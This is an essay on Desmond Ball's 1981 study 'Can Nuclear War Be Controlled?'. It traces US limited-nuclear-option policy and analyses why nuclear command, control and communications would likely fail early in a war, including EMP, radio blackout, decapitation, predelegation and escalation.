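# Desmond Ball's "Can Nuclear War Be Controlled?" and the fragility of nuclear command, from 1981 to artificial intelligence

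## Limited nuclear war and the command system it requires

*Can Nuclear War Be Controlled?* (1981) is a 51-page study by the Australian strategist Desmond Ball (1947–2016). Ball asked whether the United States and the Soviet Union could keep a nuclear war between them within limits once it had begun. He concluded that they could not count on doing so for long, because the means of controlling the war would break down early in the fighting.

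Ball thought the ability to fight a nuclear war in a measured way over many steps was fragile. LIN (1983), in *Can Nuclear War Be Controlled?*, a condensation of Ball's paper for an arms-control mailing list at MIT, notes that Ball did not argue that one or a few explosions would bring down the whole American command system, or that US forces could not receive an order to retaliate. Kampmark (2016), in *The man who sank the myth of controlled nuclear warfare*, quotes Ball's view that control stopped being credible "beyond the detonation of several tens of nuclear weapons".

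*Command, control and communications* (C3) means the people, command posts, sensors and links through which leaders learn what is happening and direct their forces. The C3 systems that serve nuclear forces are now usually called nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3. The *National Command Authority* was the Cold War US term for the leaders entitled to order the use of nuclear weapons. Burr (2005), in *To Have the Only Option That of Killing 80 Million People*, a collection of declassified war-planning documents, gives the usual definition, which is the president and the secretary of defense. LIN adds the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff.

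A *limited nuclear war* is one in which both sides use nuclear weapons but restrict their number, targets or purpose, and a *limited nuclear option* is a prepared plan for a small or selective strike. *Assured destruction* is deterrence by the ability to inflict unacceptable damage even after an enemy attack. *Escalation* is an increase in the scope or intensity of a conflict that a participant regards as crossing a threshold. The side hit by a strike may therefore see it as escalation even if the side that launched it considers it small.

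### From massive retaliation to Directive 59

Early US policy required little of nuclear forces except size. Under massive retaliation, the United States threatened a total nuclear response to any communist aggression (Waltensperger, 1986). The first Single Integrated Operational Plan (SIOP), the master plan for nuclear war, provided for a single massive strike on the Soviet Union and its allies, either in retaliation or pre-emptively. *On Limited War, Escalation Control, and Command, Control and Communications*, Waltensperger's master's thesis, written as a US Air Force captain, sets out the standard objection that if total war is suicidal for everyone in it, an opponent may conclude that the threat is a bluff.

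John F. Kennedy's administration responded in the early 1960s with flexible response, sponsored mainly by his defense secretary, Robert McNamara. It was meant to give a president a range of conventional and nuclear replies to fit the provocation. NATO adopted it in 1967. The war plan changed only modestly, giving the president a choice of attacks that were all still massive. Burr's documents show that five options replaced the single strike, differing in whether they struck first or second and in how far they spared cities. By 1971 the smallest still called for about 3,200 bombs and warheads and the largest for about 4,200. The US State Department's *Summary Report of the Inter-Agency Working Group on NSSM 169*, from 1973, puts the smallest option at 2,500 warheads.

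Richard Nixon and his national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, were first briefed on the nuclear war plan in January 1969, a week after the inauguration. They thought its options were not credible as threats and could not be used in the crises they expected to face. Kissinger spent the next five years pressing a reluctant bureaucracy for smaller options. The Soviet Union could by then answer an all-out attack with one of its own, and he worried that a president who could choose only between all-out attack and nothing would probably choose nothing, and that Soviet leaders could work this out in advance. James Schlesinger, Nixon's defense secretary, said in March 1974 that the country needed options "other than suicide or surrender". *Schlesinger's Limited Nuclear Options* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2006) treats the phrase as one of the famous declarations of the Cold War.

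Advocates also hoped that small strikes might end a war. A Pentagon panel under John Foster worked out limited options in 1972, and Kissinger's aide Philip Odeen thought they might stop the fighting quickly and at a low level of destruction. General Richard Yudkin of the Air Force had conceded in 1969 that once some weapons had gone off, pressure for an all-out attack would grow on both sides, but he thought the pressure against it would be greater. Much of the later argument depends on whether he was right.

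National Security Decision Memorandum 242, which Nixon signed on 17 January 1974, directed planners to prepare a wide range of limited nuclear options that would show an adversary both that the situation was serious and that the United States wanted to exercise restraint. Kissinger described the aim as ending a war on acceptable terms at the lowest feasible level of conflict. The plan kept large attacks in case escalation could not be controlled. According to a Carter-era assessment in US State Department records, the memorandum established the first single national policy for using both long-range nuclear weapons and those based in the theatres of war.

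Some officials had expressed doubts before Nixon signed. William Colby, the director of central intelligence, said the Soviets could misread signals and escalate. General John Meyer, who headed Strategic Air Command, doubted that they would regard any attack "exceeding a few missiles" as limited. The State Department's planning staff warned of overconfidence, and Kissinger wrote in the margin, "Good paper though I disagree with much of it."

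According to the National Security Archive's *Jimmy Carter's Controversial Nuclear Targeting Directive PD-59 Declassified* (2012), President Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, found in 1977 that most of the new options still called for massive strikes, and that nobody had settled where or how a president would conduct a limited nuclear war. He wanted both problems fixed because he thought all-out war became more likely if it was the only kind the country could fight.

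The result was Presidential Directive 59, which Jimmy Carter signed on 25 July 1980. Besides a wider choice of strikes, Carter (1980), in *Presidential Directive/NSC-59*, ordered improvements to forces, C3 and intelligence so that they would stay flexible and keep working under attack, and the United States could still bargain for an acceptable end to the war. Military staffs were to write new plans at short notice from the latest intelligence, with a reserve of the most survivable weapons kept for later stages. The drafters called the method "look-shoot-look", which meant finding a target, striking it, and assessing the damage before continuing. William Odom, Brzezinski's military assistant and a principal drafter, did not expect rapid escalation. He thought leaders on both sides would see how vulnerable they were and how scarce their weapons had become, and that "days and weeks will pass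 as we try to locate worthy targets."

Harold Brown, the defense secretary who had helped shape the directive, thought a nuclear war was unlikely to stay limited. The directive gave priority to targeting Soviet military forces and the centres that controlled them. After the press reported on it, Jeremy Stone of the Federation of American Scientists asked who would be left on the Soviet side to end the war.

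### Ball and his paper

Ball came to this subject through the history of American missiles. Hedley Bull, a theorist of international relations who had run the British government's arms control research unit, supervised his doctorate at the Australian National University in Canberra. Obituaries Australia dates the degree to 1972 and gives its subject as the Kennedy administration's strategic missile programme. Ayson (2015) recounts in *Controlling nuclear war* that Ball revised and extended the thesis into a book, *Politics and Force Levels*, published in 1980. In autumn 1981 the International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS) in London published "Can Nuclear War Be Controlled?" as Adelphi Paper 169. Ball never held a security clearance, according to The Strategist's *Oz Strategists* (2016), so he had to build his case from what a civilian academic could find out.

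The IISS had expressed similar doubts the year before in its annual *Strategic Survey*. A newspaper report of the time, *Doubts about nuclear war abilities*, quotes the institute as thinking it unlikely that leaders would have enough information for full control once an exchange had passed 50 to 100 detonations, which is close to Ball's "several tens". Both figures are expert judgements about a war nobody has fought, not measured breaking points.

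In passages that Kampmark quotes, Ball allowed that a few carefully conducted nuclear attacks, meant to demonstrate resolve, might have a "salutary effect". He objected to plans that relied on cool management of a nuclear war well beyond that point. Some of his admirers describe his position as more absolute than it was. According to Obituaries Australia, he concluded that escalation was "inevitable and irreversible" after a modest number of detonations. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Des Ball* credits him with debunking the idea that anyone could control a nuclear exchange "in any way".

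Claims about Ball's influence on US policy need more caution still. Carter's praise for him is striking, since Carter had signed Directive 59, but it dates from 2012, in a volume of essays in Ball's honour. Times Higher Education's *Desmond Ball, 1947-2016* quotes Carter as writing that Ball's "counsel and cautionary advice" had "made a great difference to our collective goal of avoiding nuclear war". In a passage that The Strategist reproduces, Carter also wrote that Ball had shown the "wishful thinking" behind ideas of controlled escalation. CityNews, a Canberra newspaper, reported that Ball had advised President Carter against nuclear strikes on Soviet targets and that Carter wrote his praise "at the time". Carter's own chapter in the volume, *Nuclear war and crisis stability* (2015), instead describes inviting Ball to a conference on arms control in April 1985, more than four years after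 leaving office, and meeting him several times over the next two or three years.

Washington also kept the doctrine Ball had criticised. In October 1981, the same season the paper appeared, Ronald Reagan replaced Directive 59 with a directive that kept its general thrust. The National Institute for Public Policy (2023), a US defence think tank, traces a continuous line from the 1974 memorandum through every later administration of either party. In *Controlling Theatre Nuclear War*, Ball (1989) noted that officials and independent analysts had become more interested in command systems over the previous decade. His paper can fairly be counted as part of that shift, but it did not turn US policy away from limited nuclear war.

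### What retaliation needs and what a limited war needs

Ball begins by distinguishing two jobs that a command system might have to do. The first is retaliation. Nuclear weapons are so destructive that a small surviving fraction of the force is enough to carry out the threat of assured destruction, so the command system only has to last long enough to send that fraction one order. Commanders don't need to know which of the enemy's bases are still working or to wait for a reply.

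In a limited nuclear war, leaders have to find out what an attack has destroyed and what has survived, and perhaps guess from the pattern what the enemy intended. They then need a plan that suits the circumstances, which may not be one prepared in advance. Their orders have to reach particular units and hold others back, and reports have to return so that they can base the next decision on the results of the last strike. Throughout, someone has to be able to talk to the enemy, to explain the limits and eventually to negotiate an end. Odom's "days and weeks" meant repeating this cycle many times while under attack.

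The physicist Ashton Carter (1985), later a US secretary of defense, identified three assumptions behind the idea of an "appropriate" response: national leaders have a clear idea of the damage they have suffered, the counterattack turns out roughly as they expected, and the enemy's leaders recognise it as appropriate. The first two depend on a country's own command system. The third also depends on the enemy's, since a government that has lost its sensors and communication links cannot tell a restrained strike from the start of an all-out attack. Waltensperger reached the same conclusion from a military perspective. He listed damage assessment and a way to end the fighting among the requirements of a limited war, and added that both sides would need to agree on what "limited" meant.

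Retaliation and controlled war also differ, less obviously, in how they use extra equipment, as LIN's condensation shows well. For retaliation, if one radio link can carry the order, any others are spares. For controlled war, each new capability makes a new option possible, planners write that option into the doctrine, and the doctrine soon depends on the capability. Suppose, for example, that a system has five parts, each with an even chance of surviving an attack, independently of the others. The chance that at least one survives is 31 in 32, or about 97 per cent, and the chance that all five survive is 1 in 32, or about 3 per cent. The same system is therefore very good for a task that needs any one part and nearly useless for a task that needs all five. Real systems fall somewhere between these extremes, and their parts do not fail independently, but the effect is in the direction Ball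 relied on.

Ball thought the new doctrine was self-defeating because, if the command system needed for measured responses failed, a president would be left with large-scale retaliation or no response, the choice Kissinger and Schlesinger had set out to escape. In LIN's account, Ball's preferred remedy was to pay more attention to non-nuclear ways of deterring the same threats.

Retaliation may be harder than this suggests, because someone alive and entitled to give the order must still give it. Brookings' summary of Bruce Blair's 1985 book *Strategic Command and Control* says that American strategists had spent 25 years on the survival of weapons and given too little thought to the command system that would have to coordinate warning and response. Even so, the Pentagon had found before Ball that this system was better suited to retaliation than to limited war. It studied the question for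 Kissinger around 1970. According to a later official history that Burr reproduces, the United States had a "good capability" to carry out a preplanned attack, but its command centres lacked the combination of survivability and capability that a limited strategic war would require.

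## Why the command system would fail early in a nuclear war

The American command system of 1981 had few essential parts, and most were at fixed, known locations. Hamre, Davison and Tarpgaard (1981), in *Strategic Command, Control, and Communications*, a study for the US Congress, counted 13 radar sites for missile warning, three national command centres, 15 posts for the commanders of nuclear forces, and eight large transmitters for reaching submarines and missile crews, or 39 installations in all. Ball's survey of the same system, as LIN condenses it, describes a patchwork to which planners kept adding parts without much thought about how the new ones would work with the old.

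### Command posts on the ground and in the air

The national command centres were meant to keep the president, or a successor, in touch with the warning sensors and the forces. One was in the Pentagon and another inside a mountain at Fort Ritchie, Maryland. Waltensperger, citing Ball, says that the strongest bunkers could withstand a blast pressure of 3,000 to 5,000 pounds per square inch, and that a 20-megaton Soviet warhead had a 95 per cent chance of destroying a target built to withstand 5,000. He counts the Pentagon centre among these bunkers, but *Doubts about nuclear war abilities* reports that the IISS thought it had no specific protection against nuclear attack. The weakest parts were the exposed antennas and cables outside, which fail at about 5 pounds per square inch, so the staff of an intact bunker might be unable to receive messages or send orders.

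The third national centre was a Boeing 747, the National Emergency Airborne Command Post, which waited on alert at Andrews Air Force Base near Washington. Soviet forces had no good way to target it in flight, but they could easily hit it on the runway. The helicopter ride from the White House to Andrews took eight minutes, according to Waltensperger, citing Ball, not counting the time needed to find the president and explain what was happening. A missile from a submarine near the coast might arrive less than five minutes after the first warning. Ashton Carter allowed ten minutes from launch, which would still leave little time to reach the plane.

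Since 1961 Strategic Air Command had kept another command aircraft, code-named Looking Glass, in the air at all times with a general on board, so a surprise attack would probably have left somebody able to pass on an order. But neither Looking Glass nor the 747 could stay up indefinitely. Both depended on runways, fuel and maintenance depots that the Soviet Union could also attack, and Carter adds that dust from thousands of explosions could damage their engines. Ball also pointed out that the 747 had little floor space, which limited how much information its staff could process just when they had to produce new options quickly.

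An order also needs someone entitled to give it. Hamre and colleagues state several times in their study for the Senate Armed Services Committee that the president alone could release nuclear weapons. LIN's condensation says the secretary of defense and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs had to concur in any order to fire, but the Senate study is the better authority, so the deaths of those two men would not have blocked an order. If the president died, officers would have had to find a lawful successor, who would then have needed a briefing on the options.

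### Satellites, radio links and the hotline

Three early-warning satellites, about 21,000 nautical miles up, detected the heat of missile launches, and radars then confirmed the detections. Other satellites carried messages, and the IISS estimated that 70 per cent of US military communications used satellites. In 1981 Soviet anti-satellite weapons could reach only low orbits, so they threatened reconnaissance and weather satellites but not the warning satellites. The warning satellites' sensors were delicate, however, and in 1975 natural gas flares temporarily blinded two American satellites.

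The ground stations were a more serious weakness. Satellites need regular instructions from the ground to keep working, and their data are useless until someone receives them. LIN describes the control stations as few, expensive to duplicate and quite unprotected. Waltensperger places the stations for the warning satellites in Colorado and Australia. An attacker could therefore destroy a ground station to disable a satellite that no weapon could reach.

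About a hundred land-based stations fed radio and cable links. Nuclear explosions at ground level could cut buried cables, and saboteurs could reach microwave towers and repeater stations, many of them unguarded. Waltensperger, citing Ball, gives a figure of 380 KGB teams organised to attack NATO command centres. To reach submarines, the Navy relied on very-low-frequency (VLF) radio, which penetrates a few metres of seawater. Once the huge shore transmitters were destroyed, relay aircraft called TACAMO would take over, each trailing an antenna several miles long. The aircraft could deliver a launch order, but a submarine captain who replied would risk revealing the boat's position. Branch, then an Air Force colonel, writes in *Fighting a Long Nuclear War* (1984) that these links were designed to deliver one attack message reliably at the start of a war, not for two-way communication or later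 orders. He also notes that most American analyses of nuclear exchanges assumed the command system would work perfectly throughout.

Washington and Moscow could use the hotline, a teletype link, to explain their intentions and perhaps arrange a ceasefire. Its American terminals were in the national command centres, so a strike on those centres would also cut the president off from the Soviet leadership. Carter added that all the terminals in both countries were in prime target areas, and that the signals travelled over vulnerable land lines and through satellite ground stations. He thought two-way shortwave radio could replace the hotline after a nuclear exchange if the two governments had agreed on the arrangements beforehand. Ball returned to the problem in *Improving Communications Links Between Moscow and Washington* (1991).

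Some communications would have survived almost any attack. Hamre and colleagues expected hundreds of smaller civilian telephone exchanges to survive even a massive strike and provide a basis for later military communications. These exchanges would have helped a government more if it had days to respond than if it had to answer the next strike within the hour.

### Electromagnetic pulse and radio blackout

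A nuclear explosion can disable electronics and radio links that its blast does not reach. Electromagnetic pulse (EMP), a short burst of radiation, can damage electronics over a wide area. When a weapon explodes more than about 19 miles up, its gamma rays knock electrons out of air molecules. The Earth's magnetic field bends the paths of these fast electrons, which makes them emit a powerful radio pulse. Waltensperger gives a typical predicted strength of 50,000 volts per metre, reached within microseconds. Power lines, long cables, large antennas and the metal skins of aircraft collect the pulse and carry a surge of current into connected equipment.

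Digital electronics run on very low voltages, so a surge that an older device would tolerate can disrupt them or burn them out. The American command system was becoming more digital each year. Only its newer parts were protected against such surges, and the 27 older command aircraft, including those that flew as Looking Glass, were not.

EMP is probably the least certain part of Ball's physical case. Estimates of how far the damage would extend vary widely. Waltensperger, citing Ball, gives a radius of 500 miles for strong effects from a one-megaton burst at 300 kilometres, while Carter thought a single burst several hundred kilometres up could cover the whole United States. Full-scale testing had ended with the 1963 treaty banning atmospheric nuclear tests, and Hamre and colleagues found technical experts divided over whether the disruption would be widespread and immediate or milder.

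Blackout disrupts radio signals as they travel through the atmosphere, without damaging the radios. High-frequency (HF) radio, or shortwave, reaches over the horizon because the ionosphere, an electrically charged layer of the upper atmosphere, bends its signals back to the ground. A nuclear burst adds free electrons to the lower ionosphere. A passing signal sets these electrons moving, and their collisions with the denser air there turn the signal's energy into heat. A one-megaton burst 200 miles up in daylight could disrupt HF radio out to 1,500 miles, and recovery could take hours.

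The absorption falls with the square of the frequency. A satellite signal at 300 megahertz therefore undergoes about 900 times less absorption than a shortwave signal at 10 megahertz, though it can still flicker as different parts of the wave cross patches of uneven density and arrive out of step. VLF signals also come through fairly well, because they travel between the ground and the underside of the ionosphere, but they carry very little information and need enormous antennas. The long-range links most likely to survive without a satellite were therefore suited to sending a short coded order, not to discussing what to do next.

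### The Soviet system

The Soviet Union had done more to protect its leaders. The IISS reported shelters for about 110,000 party and government officials, from the national level down to the city level, and 75 underground command posts inside the Moscow ring road. Soviet equipment was less advanced than American but tended to be rugged. *Air Force Magazine* judged in 1980 that the Soviet system was significantly ahead in what it had deployed.

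The Soviet command system was weak because everything depended on orders from Moscow. The institute thought commanders would show little initiative without them, and that a single break in the chain of command could paralyse the system. Moscow was also less able to find out what its own strikes had done. Paul Bracken, an American analyst whom Waltensperger quotes, thought this reduced Soviet options for limited war and could strengthen an existing tendency towards large attacks. Bunkers protect leaders, but to fight a limited war, leaders must also know what has happened and officers must be able to adapt. Blair (2014) later judged that during the Cold War neither side could risk waiting out a nuclear attack before responding, because both command systems were so fragile.

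### Incidental damage, deliberate attack and the number of warheads

How soon control would fail depends heavily on whether the enemy attacks the command system. If Soviet planners aimed only at other targets, Ball expected shortwave blackout, some EMP damage to unprotected equipment, and channels so crowded that messages went astray. If they aimed at the command system, which he thought more likely, he expected permanent physical losses as well. The CIA's *Soviet Doctrine for Nuclear Strikes on Command and Communications Systems* (1975) supports his view, finding that Soviet military writers since the late 1950s had consistently ranked American and NATO command facilities second only to nuclear forces as targets.

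According to LIN, an attack using 2 per cent of the Soviet Union's available warheads could leave the American system unable to handle enough information for a coordinated, measured response. The attack would hit land-based command posts, the bases that supported airborne ones, and control facilities, and would include several high-altitude bursts to produce EMP and blackout. Branch reproduces the Pentagon's estimate that the Soviet Union had 7,000 strategic weapons on 1 January 1981. Two per cent of that is 140 warheads, or between three and four for each of the 39 installations that Hamre and colleagues counted. LIN does not make clear whether Ball's total included shorter-range weapons, which would make the number larger.

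The other two estimates, the "several tens" of detonations that Kampmark quotes from Ball and the IISS's 50 to 100, are lower but do not contradict the 2 per cent figure, because they measure something else. The 2 per cent figure, 140 warheads, is the number needed for a systematic attack on command. The lower figures estimate the point at which leaders would lose control of a war, whatever the targets had been. Any single threshold is rough, because the harm depends heavily on the targets. Thirty warheads on Washington, the satellite stations and the main transmitters would damage control more than a hundred on remote missile silos. "Several tens" is therefore best read as an order of magnitude. All three estimates are still far below the thousands of weapons in the smallest attack options of the early 1970s.

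Carter saw some hope in the fact that the United States would most want to make a limited response when the Soviet attack had itself been limited, since its command system would then probably have suffered less than total damage. This is a good objection to any claim that control must fail at once, but Ball also thought the system could survive a few explosions. He doubted that it could support a long series of exchanges, and Carter agreed that sensors damaged in the first round would have to keep working in the second. An enemy who wanted a limited war would also have to spare the command system deliberately, contrary to the emphasis of Soviet doctrine. We cannot know from Soviet military writings how Soviet leaders would have weighed that doctrine in a crisis.

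### Plans that need every link and orders that need only one

A larger version of the earlier five-part example, also an illustration and not Ball's, includes a plan that can succeed even if some of its links are lost. Suppose a command system has ten links, each of which survives an attack independently of the others. The table gives the chance of success for three tasks.

| What the task needs | Each link 90% likely to survive | Each link 50% likely to survive |
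|---|---|---|
| All ten links | 35% | 0.1% |
| Any eight of the ten | 93% | 5.5% |
| Any one of the ten | Almost 100% | 99.9% |

Controlled war resembles the top row and retaliation the bottom one, but a defender of limited options might point to the middle row, where a plan that can tolerate the loss of any two links works 93 per cent of the time when the links are good. Planners could gain a lot by building some slack into their options, and Ball's argument is weaker against a simple demonstration strike than against an intricate campaign. If each link has only a 50 per cent chance of working, however, the same slack raises the plan's chance of success to only 5.5 per cent.

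Carter published a similar calculation in 1985. He followed a limited war from the Soviet order to attack, through the American response, to a Soviet order to stand down, and arbitrarily gave each step a 10 per cent chance of going wrong. On those assumptions, the war would end as the doctrine intended 43 per cent of the time. The steps covered how leaders read each other's intentions as well as how the equipment performed, so better radios alone would not have raised the figure much.

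All this assumes that the routes fail independently, which is optimistic. In a *common-cause failure*, one event disables several parts that were supposed to be independent. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that a single pulse disables every route. With *n* routes, each 50 per cent likely to survive if there is no such pulse, the chance that an order gets through is 0.8 × (1 − 0.5ⁿ). Ten routes give 79.9 per cent, and adding more cannot raise the chance above 80 per cent. To do better, engineers have to make the pulse less likely to disable every route, for instance by shielding some routes or using kinds of link that the pulse affects differently.

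The real system could fail in this way at many points. One strike on Washington could kill the president, destroy the Pentagon's command centre and cut the hotline. Hamre and colleagues also found that pressure to save money in peacetime had led the military to concentrate functions in fewer places. This created what they called "critical nodes", where one failure could put a major activity at risk.

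### Could the faults be repaired?

Governments could repair many of these defects, and the cost was not obviously prohibitive. Hamre and colleagues estimated that running the existing system, with the improvements already approved, would cost $13.9 billion over ten years. Making it quicker to respond and longer-lasting would add $3.9 billion. By comparison, the United States was likely to spend more than $130 billion on its strategic forces in the next five years alone. Ronald Reagan made stronger communications and control one of the five parts of the strategic programme he announced in October 1981. According to the Nautilus Institute's *Communication Disruption Attacks on NC3*, the United States spent heavily in the 1980s on hardening its communications and on clearer procedures for a chaotic war.

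Three of the new programmes addressed faults that Ball had described. One was Milstar, a satellite system due in the early 1990s. It would use extremely high frequencies, which suffer far less from blackout and which engineers can focus into narrow beams that are hard to jam. Milstar would let commanders in separate aircraft confer by secure voice during and after an attack.

The Integrated Operational Nuclear Detection System (IONDS) would put sensors on the 18 satellites of the Global Positioning System to detect the distinctive double flash of a nuclear explosion in the atmosphere. The system could locate each explosion to within a fraction of a kilometre by comparing when the flash reached several satellites, and send the result straight to command aircraft. This would help a president assess the damage by showing which American bases had been hit and where American warheads had landed,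 but it would not reveal what the enemy meant by the attack.

The Ground Wave Emergency Network (GWEN) was a chain of low-frequency radio stations linking warning radars to command posts and missile crews. Its signals travelled along the ground, which avoided the disturbed ionosphere, and its designers protected it against EMP but not against blast. Waltensperger, drawing on Bruce Blair's 1985 book, says that its value lay in the few minutes between the first high-altitude bursts and the arrival of missiles from the Soviet Union. GWEN would have helped to send a launch order, but it would have been of little use in the second week of a war.

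Blair's book was more pessimistic than Ball's paper. According to Brookings' summary, Blair concluded that the command system was too weak for effective retaliation and even invited a Soviet first strike, because after a surprise attack it might not reach either decision-makers or the units that carried out their orders. Hamre and colleagues thought in 1981 that the system could already support a prompt, massive response, and Ball was closer to their view. The disagreement depends partly on the scenario, since Blair's hardest case was a surprise attack and many of the protective measures depended on warning. If Blair was right, retaliation would be harder than Ball thought, which narrows Ball's contrast between retaliation and controlled war without making controlled war look any easier.

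In LIN's summary, Ball had already answered proposals to repair the command system. Gradual improvement cannot remove weaknesses that follow from physics or basic engineering. Low-frequency radio needs large antennas, which are hard to protect, and aircraft have to land. Attack is also cheaper than defence, so the Soviet Union could cancel out American improvements by adding to the forces that threatened them.

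The first part of this reply has held up less well than the second, because Milstar moved important traffic to frequencies at which blackout matters much less. The cost argument is strong for anything that stays in one place, since a few more warheads can overwhelm a stronger bunker. It is weaker for things the enemy cannot find, because extra warheads are of little use against them. Hamre and colleagues described command posts in trucks that would look like ordinary removal vans and move at random, with fuel and spare parts hidden in advance. Together with mobile transmitters and replacement satellites, these would cost about $1 billion to buy and $130 million a year to run.

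But a truck has room for only a small staff and modest equipment, and its crew can do less because they must stay hidden. The congressional study found the same conflict throughout the system. Sophisticated equipment for managing a battle was unlikely to last long, because equipment had to be simple to survive. Mobile posts would have made it much harder for an attacker to prevent an eventual order to retaliate, but they would have been far less useful to a president trying to direct a nuclear war strike by strike.

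## How lost control could lead to escalation

Even after a command system breaks down, a war escalates only if someone fires more weapons or fires at more sensitive targets. Ball therefore needed reasons to expect this from leaders who had lost contact with their forces or with the enemy. He gave several reasons of varying strength, one of which would apply even if all communications survived.

### From lost contact to further strikes

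The pressure to escalate can begin before anything has failed. In LIN's summary, Ball thought that leaders who knew how quickly an attack could damage their command system would be inclined to use their weapons before they lost control of them. Ashton Carter described a similar pressure, "use 'em or lose 'em", on governments whose weapons an enemy might destroy in their silos or capture on the battlefield. Stronger silos would not remove the pressure Ball described, because a president could lose the ability to choose a missile's target even if the missile itself was safe.

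The pressure to act early depends on what a leader would lose by waiting. A government with missile submarines at sea can still retaliate days later, and Carter notes that those submarines did not need rapid communications or reliable warning to do so. But by waiting it would lose the precise options, which depend most on the command system. A leader would therefore be most tempted to hurry the small strikes that planners hoped would slow a war down.

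Chatham House objects that later arguments of this kind, by the analyst James Acton, rely on hypothetical states already pushed into an escalatory posture, and that the outcome may not be inevitable. This is a fair objection to Ball too, because a president who fears losing contact with commanders can also tell them to hold their fire.

According to LIN, even fairly minor damage to the command system could leave a bomber group unable to perform its mission or delay a submarine's orders until it is too late. The enemy would then see a different attack from the one the president chose. Suppose the president orders strikes on six airfields, followed by a day's pause for talks. If the order reaches one submarine ten hours late, its missiles land during the pause, and Soviet leaders could easily conclude that the offer of talks was a trick. This would be *inadvertent escalation*, in which one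 side crosses the other's threshold without believing it has done so.

But errors can also make an attack smaller. In his paper for the Nautilus Institute, Paul Bracken describes a Cold War worry that a Soviet attack on communications would leave the United States able to make only a "ragged" response, less devastating than one from an undamaged force. An enemy might even mistake a ragged strike for restraint. Ball's reasoning works better for weapons that arrive at the wrong time or place than for weapons that are never launched.

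Ball also expected leaders to be under intense political pressure. Nuclear strikes would probably follow heavy conventional fighting, with many people already dead. In LIN's account, the public might demand retaliation or recoil from the loss of life. Civilian and military leaders might disagree, and branches of the armed forces might lobby for their own plans or quietly obstruct a decision they disliked. Waltensperger imagined a president who knows that a Soviet attack has just killed 50 million Americans and that retaliating will certainly bring attacks on American cities. He asked how the president could avoid responding, given the pressure from home and from allies.

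These pressures would exist even with a perfect command system, and a horrified public might push its leaders to stop. Ball claimed only that the pressures would not help anyone respond proportionally. Damaged communications make things worse because a president who doesn't know what the enemy has hit has little basis for disagreeing with an adviser who assumes the worst.

### Ending the war

Ball wrote, in a passage that Kampmark quotes, that controlling escalation "requires both adversaries to exercise restraint". American plans made such restraint harder. Carter's 1985 article quotes Caspar Weinberger, Reagan's defense secretary, as wanting the means "to impose termination of a major war" on favourable terms. Yet US military leaders had suggested that they might attack the Soviet leadership. Carter asked who would then be left to help end the war. Jeremy Stone had raised a similar question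 about Directive 59.

*Decapitation* is an attack meant to destroy the enemy's leadership or its means of giving orders. It may prevent some launches, but it also removes the people whom the surviving forces would obey if ordered to stop.

Carter's example of a limited war has eight steps, each with a 90 per cent chance of success, so the war has a 43 per cent chance of ending as intended. The last three steps take place on the Soviet side after the American reply. Soviet sensors have to record the counterattack correctly, Soviet leaders have to understand its purpose, and they have to send their forces an order to stand down. If, to extend Carter's example, American strikes on the Soviet command system cut the chance of success at each of these three steps from 90 to 50 per cent, the chance of the intended ending would fall to 0.9⁵ × 0.5³, or about 7 per cent. These numbers are as arbitrary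 as Carter's, but with any plausible numbers such strikes would make the intended ending less likely.

The two governments would also find it hard to talk. Officials had repeatedly rejected proposals to add voice or video to the hotline because they feared that direct contact in a crisis could cause misunderstandings. Carter wrote that without a working link, the leaders would communicate only "after a fashion, through the violent actions they ordered".

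An attacker can avoid part of this problem by sparing the enemy's leaders and their communications, at least at first. But this leaves the enemy able to direct its forces well, which generals in the middle of a war may be unwilling to accept. Cimbala (2012), in *On Nuclear War*, recalls serious efforts by academics and officials in the 1980s to study how a nuclear war could end. They had not settled the question when the Cold War ended.

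### When orders stop arriving

Lost contact may also keep nuclear forces from firing. These forces must follow two rules that conflict under stress. In Carter's terms, negative control means units do not shoot until told to, and positive control means they respond reliably to authentic orders. American bombers would have flown north, waited for a message, and turned back if none came. Many weapons also had devices that kept crews from arming them without codes from higher commanders. If an enemy destroys the command posts above such a force, the force does nothing. The Nautilus Institute's *Nuclear Command Control and Communications NC3 in Asia Pacific* calls such an attack a "perfect" strike on a command system.

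*Predelegation* gives subordinates authority in advance to use nuclear weapons in stated circumstances, and it can allow them to fire because they have lost contact with their leaders. For example, a general might have authority to fire if nuclear weapons have exploded on home territory and the capital has been silent for six hours. Forces that need an order could not fire during that silence, but the general could. If the president later agrees to a ceasefire but cannot reach the forces, those that need an order will observe it by default, while the general may fire without ever having heard of it.

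A communications failure can therefore stop a war or enlarge it, depending on what a government decided years earlier about who may fire. Ball's argument that lost control leads to escalation holds only if commanders have some authority to fire granted in advance (predelegation), or if leaders fire early because they expect to lose contact. Otherwise, the failure of a command system mainly causes delay.

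Governments still have a reason to predelegate. If an enemy believes that destroying a few command posts would silence the whole force, it has a strong incentive to attack them. Predelegation removes that incentive but makes it more likely that someone will use the weapons by mistake or without permission. Specialists sum up the conflict by saying that weapons must always work when the proper authority orders their use and never otherwise. The Nautilus Institute's *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons* illustrates this with the film *Dr. Strangelove*, in which the Soviets build a doomsday device that an American attack will trigger automatically, and the Americans give too much authority to an unbalanced wing commander. These measures make each side's retaliation more certain, but together they lead to the destruction of the world.

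American practice seems to have moved some way from the president's sole launch authority of 1981 towards predelegating that authority. Bracken lists predelegation among the procedures that the United States clarified later in the decade, along with the line of succession and rules for finding out who was alive and able to take charge. These changes made retaliation more certain, as intended, but they may also have made nuclear weapons more likely to be used if the command system broke down. Ball co-wrote *Crisis Stability and Nuclear War*, a 1987 American Academy of Arts and Sciences study that discussed such delegation.

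A government can try to guard against both unauthorised use and a strike on its leadership by keeping tight control of its nuclear weapons in peacetime and loosening it in a crisis. Press (2019), in *NC3 and Crisis Instability*, explains why this is dangerous. Dispersed weapons remain usable after a strike on the leadership only if people lower in the chain of command can launch them, which raises the risk of unauthorised use. An enemy that sees the weapons leave their bases may also think an attack is coming and strike first.

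### The case for limited options

Even if Ball was right about all of this, it doesn't follow that a government should give up limited nuclear options. Elbridge Colby's *The Need for Limited Nuclear Options* makes the best case for keeping them. Colby, who became the Pentagon's under secretary for policy in 2025, wrote the chapter in about 2014. At the time, he thought a massive nuclear attack was much less likely than during the Cold War and a smaller nuclear conflict was more plausible.

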